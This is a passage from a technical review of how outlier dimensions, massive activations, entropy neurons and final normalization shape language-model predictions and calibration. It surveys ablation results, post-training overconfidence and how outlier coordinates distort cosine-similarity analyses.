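Massive activations mostly disappear before the model computes its logits, so they can affect a prediction only by influencing other layers. Last-layer outlier dimensions affect the output directly. Macocco and colleagues measured them after the final normalization, in the vector that the unembedding matrix turns into logits. This direct effect makes them the most likely kind of outlier to affect confidence. In five of the eight models, however, the experiments suggest they have the narrower role of raising the scores of common words regardless of context.

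### Removing them, and keeping nothing else

The 50,000 test fragments came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each fragment had 101 words. The models read the first 100 and predicted the first token of the last word. The researchers repeated the test after setting the outlier dimensions to zero, and again after setting all the non-outlier dimensions to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Accuracy, only outliers kept | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Distinct tokens predicted, outliers zeroed |
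|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| llama-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
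| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Pythia lost a fifth of its correct predictions when 36 of its 5,120 coordinates were zeroed, and Qwen lost more than a third. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The random coordinates held much smaller values, so this control doesn't match the size of the disturbance. But no normalization follows the zeroing, so the other coordinates keep their usual size, which avoids a problem with ablating massive activations.

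The number of distinct tokens predicted is more informative about what the outliers do. Without the outliers, seven of the eight models predicted a wider range of tokens, whereas a badly damaged model tends to fall back on a few common words, as Llama-7B did without its super weight.

Keeping only the outliers had the reverse effect. Pythia then predicted just 195 different tokens across the 50,000 fragments, including "the" 15,272 times and "a" 5,015 times. One of those two words is correct 7.5% of the time, so a model with almost no information about the context can still score a few percent by guessing them. When the researchers instead kept an equal number of random coordinates (36), Pythia predicted about 7,250 different tokens and its accuracy stayed below 0.1%.

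Macocco and colleagues also plotted how often each model predicted a token against how common that token is in WikiText, on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 would mean the model predicts tokens in proportion to their frequency. Pythia's slope was 1.35, so it predicted common tokens too often. Without the outliers, its slope was 0.74 and it predicted them too rarely. The slope fell in every model except stable-12b, though only slightly in opt-13b and gemma-9b.

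### Splitting a logit in two

A token's logit is a sum over coordinates, so it splits exactly into the outliers' share and everything else's:

logit(t) = Σ_{i in O} cᵢ · u_{t,i} + Σ_{i not in O} cᵢ · u_{t,i}

Here c is the final vector, u_t is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, and O is the set of outlier dimensions. When Pythia predicts one of the common words that its outliers favor, the first sum is typically around 5. The second sum is about as large, although it covers 5,084 coordinates and the first only 36.

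Macocco and colleagues found that the outliers favor "the" even when the model predicts another word. They looked at tokens that a model predicts equally often with and without its outliers, such as "States" in Pythia. In contexts where Pythia predicted "States", the outliers still added about 5 to the logit of "the" and only a little to that of "States", but the other coordinates raised the logit of "States" above that of "the". Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen behaved the same way.

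A simplified example with three tokens shows the arithmetic. The numbers are invented, except for the push of 5 toward "the", which is close to Pythia's. The text so far ends in "the United".

| | the | a | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimensions | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| All other dimensions | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Logit | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Probability | 4.7% | 0.6% | 94.6% |

The context outweighs the outliers' push toward common words, so "States" gets the highest probability. If the other dimensions gave all three tokens the same score, the outliers alone would determine the probabilities, and "the" would get 72%. The outliers therefore supply a default that matters most when the context provides little information about the next token.

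In OLMo, the outliers lower the logits of both common and uncommon tokens, but they lower the common ones less. This still favors common tokens, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In opt-13b and gemma-9b, the outliers' contributions to a token's logit nearly cancel, which explains why removing them changes so little. These are also the only two of the eight models that use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Macocco and colleagues did not test whether that matters, and they leave the role of outliers in these models open.

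### Where the push is stored

A push that barely depends on context works like a constant added to the logits, and older models have a parameter that can add one. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied the bias of the last LayerNorm in GPT-2 and BERT, a fixed vector that the model adds just before it computes logits. Removing it made common words less likely and rare words more likely. With the bias at half strength during generation, GPT-2 large produced slightly more varied text, and its perplexity rose only from 12.7 to 12.9. GPT-2 small depended on the bias far more, and removing it entirely raised perplexity from 19.4 to 65.9.

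Five of Macocco and colleagues' eight models have no such bias, so they must store the default elsewhere. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) locates a preference for common tokens in the geometry of the unembedding matrix. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) splits that matrix into components ranked by strength and finds that the strongest and weakest affect common tokens most. Outlier dimensions are therefore one of several places where models store this preference. Macocco and colleagues also found many coordinates that closely track word frequency but aren't outliers.

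The researchers broke the last feed-forward block's down-projection matrix into its strongest output directions and marked the coordinates where each direction spikes, to see which weights make the outliers large. In Pythia's second-strongest direction, 25 of the 43 spikes fell on outlier dimensions, compared with about 0.3 expected by chance. The weights and biases of the final LayerNorm also spike at many of the same coordinates. In Llama and OPT, the outliers' large size seems to come only from the feed-forward block, while in stable-12b it comes mostly from the normalization weights. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not alter those weights and check whether the outliers shrank.

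These dimensions have large normalization weights, unlike the persistent outliers that Qiu and colleagues describe. The persistent outliers have very small normalization weights, so they almost vanish from the normalized vector and affect the output mainly by shrinking the other coordinates. They do not favor particular tokens.

### When the push appears in training

In saved checkpoints of pythia-12b, the preference for common words appears before the outlier dimensions. At step 500 of 143,000, the model had one outlier dimension, and removing it changed nothing. Yet it already overused words such as "the", "that" and "and", and predicted only 667 different tokens.

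By step 4,000 the model had 38 outlier dimensions, only 11 of which were in the final set, and removing them lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The drop grew to 3.3 points at step 16,000 and 8.7 at the end. Over the same period, the full model's predictions became more varied. Macocco and colleagues infer that an early tendency to predict common words became concentrated in a few dimensions, which left the others free to respond to context. They retitled the published version *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025). The checkpoints are consistent with their explanation, but they come from a single training run.

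### The opposite result in BERT

BERT predicts hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT Busters* that two of its 768 coordinates, 308 and 381, have unusually large LayerNorm parameters in most layers. When they zeroed those parameters in all 12 layers, 48 of the model's 110 million, the prediction loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing two random coordinates instead gave a loss of 2.31. Fine-tuning after the removal could largely repair the damage. On a test of sentence similarity, removing the two coordinates after fine-tuning lowered the score by 44.1 points, but removing them before fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.6.

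In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) counted which words BERT predicted with and without these outliers, using 200,000 Wikipedia sentences. Without them, BERT predicted common words more often and rare words less often, the opposite of what Macocco and colleagues found. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in the type of model and the criteria for outliers may explain the conflict.

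The researchers also intervened in different places. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed the outliers in every layer, whereas Macocco and colleagues changed only the final vector. Without its outliers, BERT also lost the attention pattern in which most tokens attend to a few special tokens and punctuation marks. A model that can no longer use its context properly may fall back on common words, which could hide any effect the outliers have at the output. Kobayashi and colleagues' bias experiment supports this reading. When they removed only the final LayerNorm bias from BERT, common words became less likely, as they did in GPT-2, so the type of model can't be the whole explanation.

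Location can't be the whole explanation either, because stable-12b is an exception. It generates text from left to right like the other seven models, and the researchers changed only its final vector. Yet its predictions narrowed from 8,029 distinct tokens to 1,821, and its frequency slope rose from 1.27 to 1.72. This result resembles BERT's, and nobody has explained why.

Both groups agree that word frequency matters. Puccetti and colleagues tested this by training three small BERT models on differently prepared text. For one model, they replaced many occurrences of common tokens with rare ones. Removing that model's most damaging outlier lowered its accuracy on a reasoning task by 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 and 31.8 points for the other two models. The model with fewer common tokens was also less accurate to begin with, which may partly explain the smaller drop.

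### An older result that looks like confidence

Dettmers and colleagues reported in 2022 that removing outlier features cut the mean top-1 softmax probability from about 40% to about 20%. Read alone, this frequently quoted result seems to mean that the models became half as sure of their next word.

The probability in question is an attention weight, which the paper's introduction calls "attention softmax". The method confirms this. Dettmers and colleagues zeroed the outlier features at the input to each attention block, one layer at a time, and passed the unaltered values on to the next layer. A model computes its output probabilities only once, after the last layer, so a layer-by-layer comparison makes sense only for attention. Without the outlier features, heads spread their attention more evenly. The largest attention weight fell from 55% to 10% in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters,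 but only from 32% to 24% in the smallest model trained by Meta. Removing random features lowered it by at most 0.3 percentage points.

The 600 to 1,000% rise in perplexity comes from a separate run, in which the zeroed values did carry through to the output. Predictions got worse, but that can happen whether a model is too sure or too unsure. In a later experiment of the same kind by Raman and colleagues, removing outlier channels raised perplexity from 7.83 to as much as 61.94. In the projections that feed attention, though, with a looser definition of "outlier", removing the outliers raised perplexity less than removing as many random channels (10.97 versus 14.04), the reverse of the usual result. How much outliers matter therefore depends on the layer and the threshold.

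### A preference for common words is not overconfidence

A model can choose common words too often and still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose that "the" is the most likely next word in ten contexts, with a true probability of 30% in each, and that the model assigns it exactly 30%. If the model always outputs its top choice, it will output "the" ten times and be right about three times. It overpredicts "the" by a factor of about three, even though the probability it assigns is correct. Pythia's slope of 1.35 is based on counts of top choices, so it is not evidence of overconfidence.

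Removing the outliers can make the model more or less confident, depending on the context. In the three-token example, it raises the probability of "States" from 94.6% to 99.9%, because "States" loses less support than its main rivals. In a context that favors "the", where the other dimensions contribute 4 to "the", 3.5 to "a" and 0 to "States", removing the outliers lowers the probability of "the" from 82% to 62%.

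Macocco and colleagues also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. Higher values are worse. Pythia's median surprisal rose from 1.9 to 2.8, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 15% to 6%. In Qwen it fell from about 25% to 4%. Surprisal depends both on how much a model knows and on how well its probabilities match its accuracy, so a model that ignores the context and always assigns each word its overall frequency would have high surprisal but perfect calibration.

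Measuring the effect on calibration also requires the average probability that the model gives its top choice. Pythia's accuracy fell by 8.7 points without the outliers. If its average top probability fell by the same amount, the gap between confidence and accuracy stayed the same. A smaller fall would mean that the ablation pushed the model toward overconfidence, and a larger one toward underconfidence. No published study appears to have reported this comparison, or an expected calibration error, after removing outlier dimensions.

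The closest experiment tests features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler parts, rather than outlier dimensions. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) removes 300 of these features one at a time and measures expected calibration error after each removal. The error changed by an average of 0.0125 percentage points, while the paper's proposed steering method improved calibration by more than 15 points. Each feature is a direction that can mix many coordinates, so the result doesn't show what removing an outlier dimension would do, but the same procedure would work for outlier dimensions.

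Kobayashi and colleagues made one comparison that resembles calibration. They averaged a model's predicted probabilities over many contexts and measured how far the average was from the word frequencies in the training text. Removing the final bias raised this distance from 0.20 to 0.39 in BERT-base and from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in the largest GPT-2. So the push toward common words brings a model's average predictions closer to the word frequencies in its training text. The comparison doesn't measure whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

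A default toward common words could still affect a model's answers, since the most familiar answer is sometimes wrong. *The Direction of Ignorance* cites a 2025 experiment that removed a direction associated with overall token frequency to make a model rely less on such defaults. That direction comes from earlier research on token frequency neurons. Macocco and colleagues leave open whether those neurons and the outlier dimensions are part of the same mechanism.

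Fine-tuning may also change what these dimensions do. After Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on machine-learning abstracts, the correlation between its final bias and the abstracts' word frequencies rose from 0.38 to 0.62. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff studied dimensions with exceptionally high variance and found that they persist through fine-tuning, after which a single one could be enough to perform a task with few errors. Such a dimension varies with the input in a useful way. The nearly constant push was found in pretrained models completing Wikipedia text, so it may not be present in models that developers have trained further to answer questions.

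## How the final normalization step sets confidence

Last-layer outlier dimensions change a prediction by adding more to some logits than to others. A component of the final vector can also make a model less confident without favoring any token, because the final normalization divides the whole vector by its size. A very large value could lower confidence this way even if the unembedding matrix gave it no weight.

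### How a component without logits lowers confidence

Suppose the final vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts, s and n. The unembedding matrix turns s into logits, while n adds almost nothing to any logit. RMSNorm divides both parts by the root mean square of the whole vector, so the logits are

logits = W · s / √((‖s‖² + ‖n‖²) / d)

Here W is the unembedding matrix with the learned normalization weights multiplied into it, ‖s‖ and ‖n‖ are the lengths of s and n, and d is the number of coordinates. Increasing ‖n‖ raises the denominator without changing the numerator, so every logit shrinks by the same factor.

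Suppose that n is zero at first and the logits of three tokens are 4, 2 and 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. If n grows to about 1.73 times the length of s, the whole vector becomes twice as long, so normalization halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0.5. The probabilities are then 63%, 23% and 14%. The tokens keep the same order, but their probabilities are more spread out. Entropy, defined as −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures this spread and rises from 0.52 to 0.91. Setting a language model's temperature to 2 has the same effect, because the temperature is a number that divides all logits.

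Whether the change helps depends on how often the model is right. The larger vector improves the model's calibration if the top token is correct 63% of the time in such contexts, but makes the model underconfident if the token is correct 84% of the time. An n of constant size acts like a fixed temperature, so n has to vary with the context to lower confidence only where the model is likely to be wrong.

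### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last layer vary n in this way. In *VISIT* (2023), Katz and Belinkov found neurons in the late layers of GPT-2 Medium with unusually large output weights that spread their effect almost evenly over the vocabulary. They suggested that these neurons add a kind of constant bias. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues independently found similar neurons and named them entropy neurons because raising their activations changed the entropy of the output. They also found an "anti-entropy" neuron that lowered the entropy, and cases where raising an entropy neuron's activation had the opposite of the usual effect.

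Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They started from the observation that some last-layer neurons keep large output weights despite weight decay, which suggests that they do something useful, yet barely affect the logits directly. To find these neurons, they multiplied each last-layer neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix and calculated the variance of the result across the vocabulary, after correcting for the lengths of the vectors. Low variance means that the neuron adds nearly the same amount to every logit, which softmax cancels out. Six neurons in GPT-2 Small had both low variance and large weights.

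The second measure shows where these neurons write. A singular value decomposition breaks the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small into 768 perpendicular directions, ranked by how strongly each one affects the logits. The strength drops to nearly zero around direction 755. Stolfo and colleagues treated the last 12 directions as an effective null space, meaning a set of directions that the matrix maps to almost nothing, and calculated the share of each neuron's output that falls in it:

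ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w‖ / ‖w‖

Here w is the neuron's vector of output weights and V₀ contains the 12 directions. A neuron with random output weights would have a ρ of about 0.125. The entropy neurons write almost entirely to the null space, so their ρ is close to 1.

Training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, may help create this space. The weakest directions in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model were even weaker in a version trained with dropout.

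To test whether normalization transmits the effect, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in prediction loss twice, once letting the final normalization recompute its divisor and once freezing the divisor at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two results were about the same. For entropy neurons, freezing the divisor removed about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where most of the effect reaches the output directly through the logits.

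Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small illustrates this. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes". The neuron was strongly active at that point and kept the loss from rising further. Across many tokens, it worked like a hedge, slightly worsening predictions that were already right and reducing the loss from confident mistakes.

Neuron 2378 had its largest effect on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 a sequence of 100 tokens followed by an identical copy, and tracked its predictions during the second copy, where it could work out each token from the first. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average on the first copy, the entropy of the output fell by as much as 70%.

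The signal comes from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict what followed it. When the researchers switched off one such head by forcing all its attention onto the first token, the usual attention sink, the neuron's activation dropped substantially. It returned nearly to its first-copy level when they switched off other induction heads as well. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) builds on this connection to investigate whether entropy neurons also help regulate how much a model copies from its context.

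These experiments measure the entropy of next-token predictions, which Stolfo and colleagues call a rough proxy for confidence. They did not test whether entropy neurons matter when a model answers questions or reasons through a problem.

### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also described neurons that change confidence by acting directly on the logits. Without information about the context, a model's best prediction is to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. In Pythia-410m, less certain predictions were closer to this frequency distribution. Neurons that move the output toward or away from it can therefore change the model's confidence.

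The researchers represented token frequency as a direction in logit space. Each token's entry is the logarithm of its frequency in the training text, minus the average log frequency over all tokens. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average, as before, and then restored the logits' original component along the frequency direction. If restoring it undid much of the change in loss, the neuron affected loss mainly through token frequency. They found such neurons in Pythia-410m, Pythia-1b and GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small, however, the entropy neurons moved the output toward or away from the frequency distribution much more than the token frequency neurons did.

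Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410m makes predictions less confident and brings them closer to the token frequency distribution. Unexpectedly, it does this by lowering the logits of common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. Macocco and colleagues measured a similar excess of common words in the larger Pythia-12b. Outlier dimensions could contribute to the excess that this neuron corrects, but the two results come from different models, and neither team tested for a connection.

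### Removing normalization

If entropy neurons work through normalization, they should stop working in a model without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. LayerNorm divides each vector by its own standard deviation. The researchers replaced that divisor with a fixed average, one normalization step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement so it could adapt. For comparison, they trained other copies for just as long with normalization intact.

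The same three entropy neurons stood out in every version of GPT-2 Medium. In the original model, replacing their activations with averages lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without normalization, the same replacement changed neither. This result was almost guaranteed, because a last-layer neuron can affect the output only directly through the logits or through the normalization divisor, and these neurons barely affect the logits directly. But it confirms the mechanism by a different method from freezing the divisor.

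Without normalization, the neurons lost their effect but kept their large output weights, and the null space they wrote to was almost the same as in the comparison model. Additional training with normalization intact also weakened the neurons' effect, which Baroni and colleagues attribute to their training settings. A neuron can therefore keep the weights of an entropy neuron while doing less, or nothing, to regulate confidence.

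The GPT-2 Medium without normalization was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and its expected calibration error was 0.034, compared with about 0.019. (The paper lists the original's error as 0.0019, but its confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 indicates a misprint.) Losing three entropy neurons can't explain all of this, since averaging their activations lowered entropy by only 3%, while the full change was about 12%. In GPT-2 Small, removing the three neurons from the comparison model brought its entropy to the level of the model without normalization, but their losses still differed by about 0.06. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the attention and feed-forward blocks may also handle uncertainty less well now that their inputs vary more in size.

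Results for GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four, show why entropy alone is a poor measure of overconfidence:

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Extra training, normalization kept | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| Extra training, normalization removed | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.025 |

The version with the lowest entropy was as well calibrated as the original. The version without normalization was less confident than the lowest-entropy version but worse calibrated. GPT-2 XL was also an exception in the neuron test. Baroni and colleagues write that removing its top three entropy neurons made it more confident "rather than" less, and they present this as a difference from the smaller models. But GPT-2 Medium also became more confident, so it isn't clear whether XL became more or less confident.

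### Calibration from layer to layer

Entropy neurons in the last layer may be only the end of a longer process. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured how accuracy and calibration change with depth. After each layer, they applied the final normalization and unembedding matrix to the residual stream to get the answer the model would give if it ended there. Their main test was MMLU, about 14,000 four-choice questions on subjects from law to physics.

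In Phi-2, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, accuracy stayed near chance (25%) until about layer 22 and leveled off by layer 26. Calibration error then kept rising, peaked near layer 28, and fell until the last layer, while accuracy barely changed. Joshi and colleagues call the final stretch a confidence correction phase and found the same pattern in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B. They could not separate better calibration from better answers on tests of grammar, sentiment and cause and effect, because accuracy on those tests kept improving through the late layers.

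The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied are only in the last layer, so they can't explain why calibration improves in the layers just before it. The peak may also come partly from the method, which applies the unembedding matrix to earlier layers. In training, Phi-2 applied that matrix only to the last layer's output, so an earlier layer can look overconfident just because the matrix doesn't fit its vectors.

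Joshi and colleagues next tried to capture the correction in a single direction. They took the change that each of the last three layers makes to the residual stream, rescaled each change to length 1, and averaged the three:

c = (c₂₉ + c₃₀ + c₃₁) / 3

Adding a small multiple of c to Phi-2's residual stream lowered its calibration error without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But similar directions gave inconsistent results in the Mistral and LLaMA models, so the evidence is limited to Phi-2 and the single direction is not a general way to control confidence.

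The mechanism described at the start of this section may also explain part of the effect. Adding a vector usually makes the residual stream longer, and normalization then shrinks the logits, whatever the vector represents. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the improvement comes from length alone.

Joshi and colleagues found that c is not aligned with the null space, so it probably doesn't work the way entropy neurons do. They also tested the null space by deleting the weakest 5%, 10% or 15% of directions from the unembedding matrix. Accuracy barely changed, and calibration got slightly better in some cases and slightly worse in others. They conclude that the null space has a limited role in calibration, but their test leaves the main mechanism intact because it doesn't remove anything from the residual stream. Whatever entropy neurons write there still makes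 the vector longer, and normalization still divides by its full size. A better test would delete the null-space part of the final vector before normalization.

### Whether outliers use this mechanism

Massive activations seem well suited to lowering confidence in this way, because they are enormous and can have very little direct effect on the logits. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) reports that an early feed-forward block in LLaMA2-13B writes a very long vector at the first token, and that almost all of this vector lies within the 5% of directions that affect the logits least. In the models where researchers have found entropy neurons, these neurons also write to the directions with the least effect on the logits.

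A massive activation at the first token doesn't enlarge the vector used to predict the next token. That vector is at the last position, and the final normalization step divides each position's vector by its own divisor. Late layers also cancel the massive activation before this step. In LLaMA2-13B, it is replaced by a vector that represents the model's predictions for the start of a text.

Without that cancellation, the model could hardly make a confident prediction at the first token. In the earlier example of 4,096 coordinates, one value of 1,000 made all the others about sixteen times smaller. If the unembedding matrix gave the large value no weight, the logits 4, 2 and 1 would shrink to about 0.26, 0.13 and 0.06, and the top token's probability would fall from 84% to 37%, barely above the one-in-three chance level. The same applies at a period or line break that carries a massive activation,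 since the model also predicts a token there.

Cancedda tested what the low-effect directions do at positions after the first token by swapping their contents between unrelated texts. The swap left the first token unchanged, because its vector is the same in every text, and raised the loss only slightly. Removing those contents from the first token alone did clear damage. Cancedda concludes that these directions mainly support attention sinks. This is compatible with the evidence on entropy neurons, because their effect could easily go unnoticed in an experiment that measures only loss. In GPT-2 Medium, removing them lowered entropy about thirty times as much as it changed the loss.

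Massive activations may still affect confidence indirectly. Induction heads drive entropy neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small, and attention heads commonly attend mostly to the first token when they have nothing to copy. If zeroing a massive activation destroyed this attention sink, those heads would pass on information they normally suppress, and the entropy neurons would receive abnormal input. The model's confidence would then change, but as part of a general disruption that also ruins its other predictions.

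Last-layer outlier dimensions are present at the position and layer where the final normalization is applied, so they directly enlarge its divisor. If they hold a fraction f of the final vector's squared length, removing them before normalization would multiply every other coordinate by 1/√(1 − f). Those coordinates' contributions to the logits would grow by 41% if f were one half and double if f were three quarters. Macocco and colleagues zeroed the outlier dimensions after normalization, when the divisor was already fixed, so their experiment shows only the direct push toward common words. Repeating it with the dimensions zeroed before normalization would show whether they also lower the model's confidence.

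The persistent outliers that Qiu and colleagues described may fit the mechanism best, since they act mainly by shrinking the other coordinates. But an outlier that is nearly constant only sets an overall scale, which larger weights in the unembedding matrix could offset during training. An outlier could regulate confidence only if its size in the final vector changed across contexts.

Entropy neurons and outlier dimensions would be parts of one mechanism if the neurons wrote mainly to the outlier coordinates. This is easy to check from a model's weights. For a neuron with output weights w and a set O of outlier coordinates, the share of its output that goes to the outliers is

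share = Σ_{i in O} wᵢ² / ‖w‖²

Pythia-12b has 36 outliers among its 5,120 coordinates, so a neuron with random weights would have a share of about 0.7%. A much larger share in an entropy neuron would be evidence of overlap. A large overlap seems less likely for the last-layer outlier dimensions in models like Pythia, because those coordinates add substantially to the logits, while entropy neurons mostly write in directions that don't affect the logits.

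The nearest available evidence is from layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium, where Katz and Belinkov plotted the output weights of high-norm neurons. The weights were far larger in three coordinates than in the rest. Because these neurons are almost always active, the researchers concluded that they help create outlier dimensions in the residual stream. Similar neurons occur in each of the last six layers, but the plotted layer is four before the final one. Katz and Belinkov also ran no intervention, so it is still unclear whether the three coordinates affect confidence. A neuron that is active at a steady level in every context can't signal that one prediction is less certain than another.

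### Overconfidence after post-training

Post-training turns a base model into a chat model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and often continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that are correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several studies in which base models were generally well calibrated when predicting the next token, but post-training made their calibration significantly worse. If entropy neurons regulate confidence, post-training might have altered them.

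Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for such a change. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and chose from these the ten with the lowest variance across logits. They then counted how many of the ten stayed the same after post-training. "Instruct" in the table means the developer's final chat model.

| Base model | Compared with | Shared entropy neurons, out of 10 |
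|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT only | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | Instruct | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT only | 8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Instruct | 9 |

This overlap can't be due to chance, since the last feed-forward block of LLaMA2-7B has 11,008 neurons. The shared neurons also had similar weights. A score that combines a neuron's output size with its variance across logits changed by less than 1% of its usual value in four comparisons and by about 2% in LLaMA2-7B. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models.

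That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Output weights show what a neuron can do when it is active, but its effect also depends on how active it is, which post-training could change by altering earlier layers. In the GPT-2 models without normalization, for example, Du and colleagues' method would have found the same top three neurons even though they no longer had any effect. Even the ordinary additional training that Baroni and colleagues used for comparison weakened the neurons while leaving them in place. The comparison of weights does show that post-training doesn't replace the entropy neurons with different ones. To find out whether these neurons contribute to overconfidence, researchers would have to average out the same neurons in the base and chat versions and compare the effect on calibration error.

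More recent work points to what post-training rewards. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared versions of Qwen3-4B on seven benchmarks and concluded that training by maximum likelihood, as SFT does, produces calibrated confidence, while optimizing a reward produces overconfidence. A simplified example shows why. Suppose that in a certain kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and the model gives A with probability p. Its expected score under the two kinds of training is

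maximum likelihood: 0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p)

reward for correct answers: 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

The first is highest at p = 0.7, which is perfectly calibrated. The second is highest at p = 1, where the model always answers A with complete confidence. The paper's remedy is another round of SFT after reinforcement learning, which reportedly restores reliable confidence and keeps the performance gains.

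But SFT doesn't always help. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a 2023 analysis that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as primary causes of poor calibration. The findings may be compatible, because maximum likelihood calibrates a model only to its training data. If the example answers all sound confident, a model could learn to sound equally sure about questions it can't answer.

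The chat format also affects confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. It also attributes overconfidence to scoring rules that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, because a model then loses nothing by guessing.

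A model can become more confident and also better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two coding models, OpenCoder and DeepSeekCoder. Instruction tuning made both models more certain about programs that failed their tests. The base version of DeepSeekCoder tended to be more certain about failing programs than about working ones. After tuning, it ranked working programs above failing ones slightly more often than not, with a score of about 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. A mechanism that shrinks all logits equally could correct the excess certainty, but it would do little to help the model tell working programs from failing ones.

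*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified internal components of instruction-tuned models that inflate the models' stated confidence. Changing only the top ten greatly improved calibration. The paper describes these components as a compact causal core, but not the whole system by which a model estimates its confidence. It studied only instruction-tuned models, so it is still unknown whether post-training creates these components or strengthens ones that base models already have.

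## How outlier dimensions mislead the tools that look for directions

Outlier dimensions can mislead researchers even when they have no special effect on a model's behavior. Much of the research on refusal and honesty involves finding a direction in activation space, such as the one that separates refused requests from answered ones. The usual tools for finding and comparing directions give more weight to coordinates with larger values. If one coordinate is far larger than the rest, a supposed refusal or truthfulness direction may consist mostly of that coordinate.

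### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) score 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. Without the first coordinate, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which score 0.

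Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that this happens in real language models. Because the numerator is a sum, they could calculate how much each coordinate added to the score for 500,000 random pairs of tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the later layers, between one and five coordinates, which they named rogue dimensions, supplied most of the similarity. In layer 11 of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates supplied 99.6% of the similarity, and two random tokens had an average similarity of 0.98.

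Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate and compared the similarity scores of token pairs before and after. In XLNet's last layer, the new scores explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones, so that one coordinate had largely determined which tokens looked alike. A large but constant coordinate would have raised every score by a similar amount and might have left the ranking of pairs intact.

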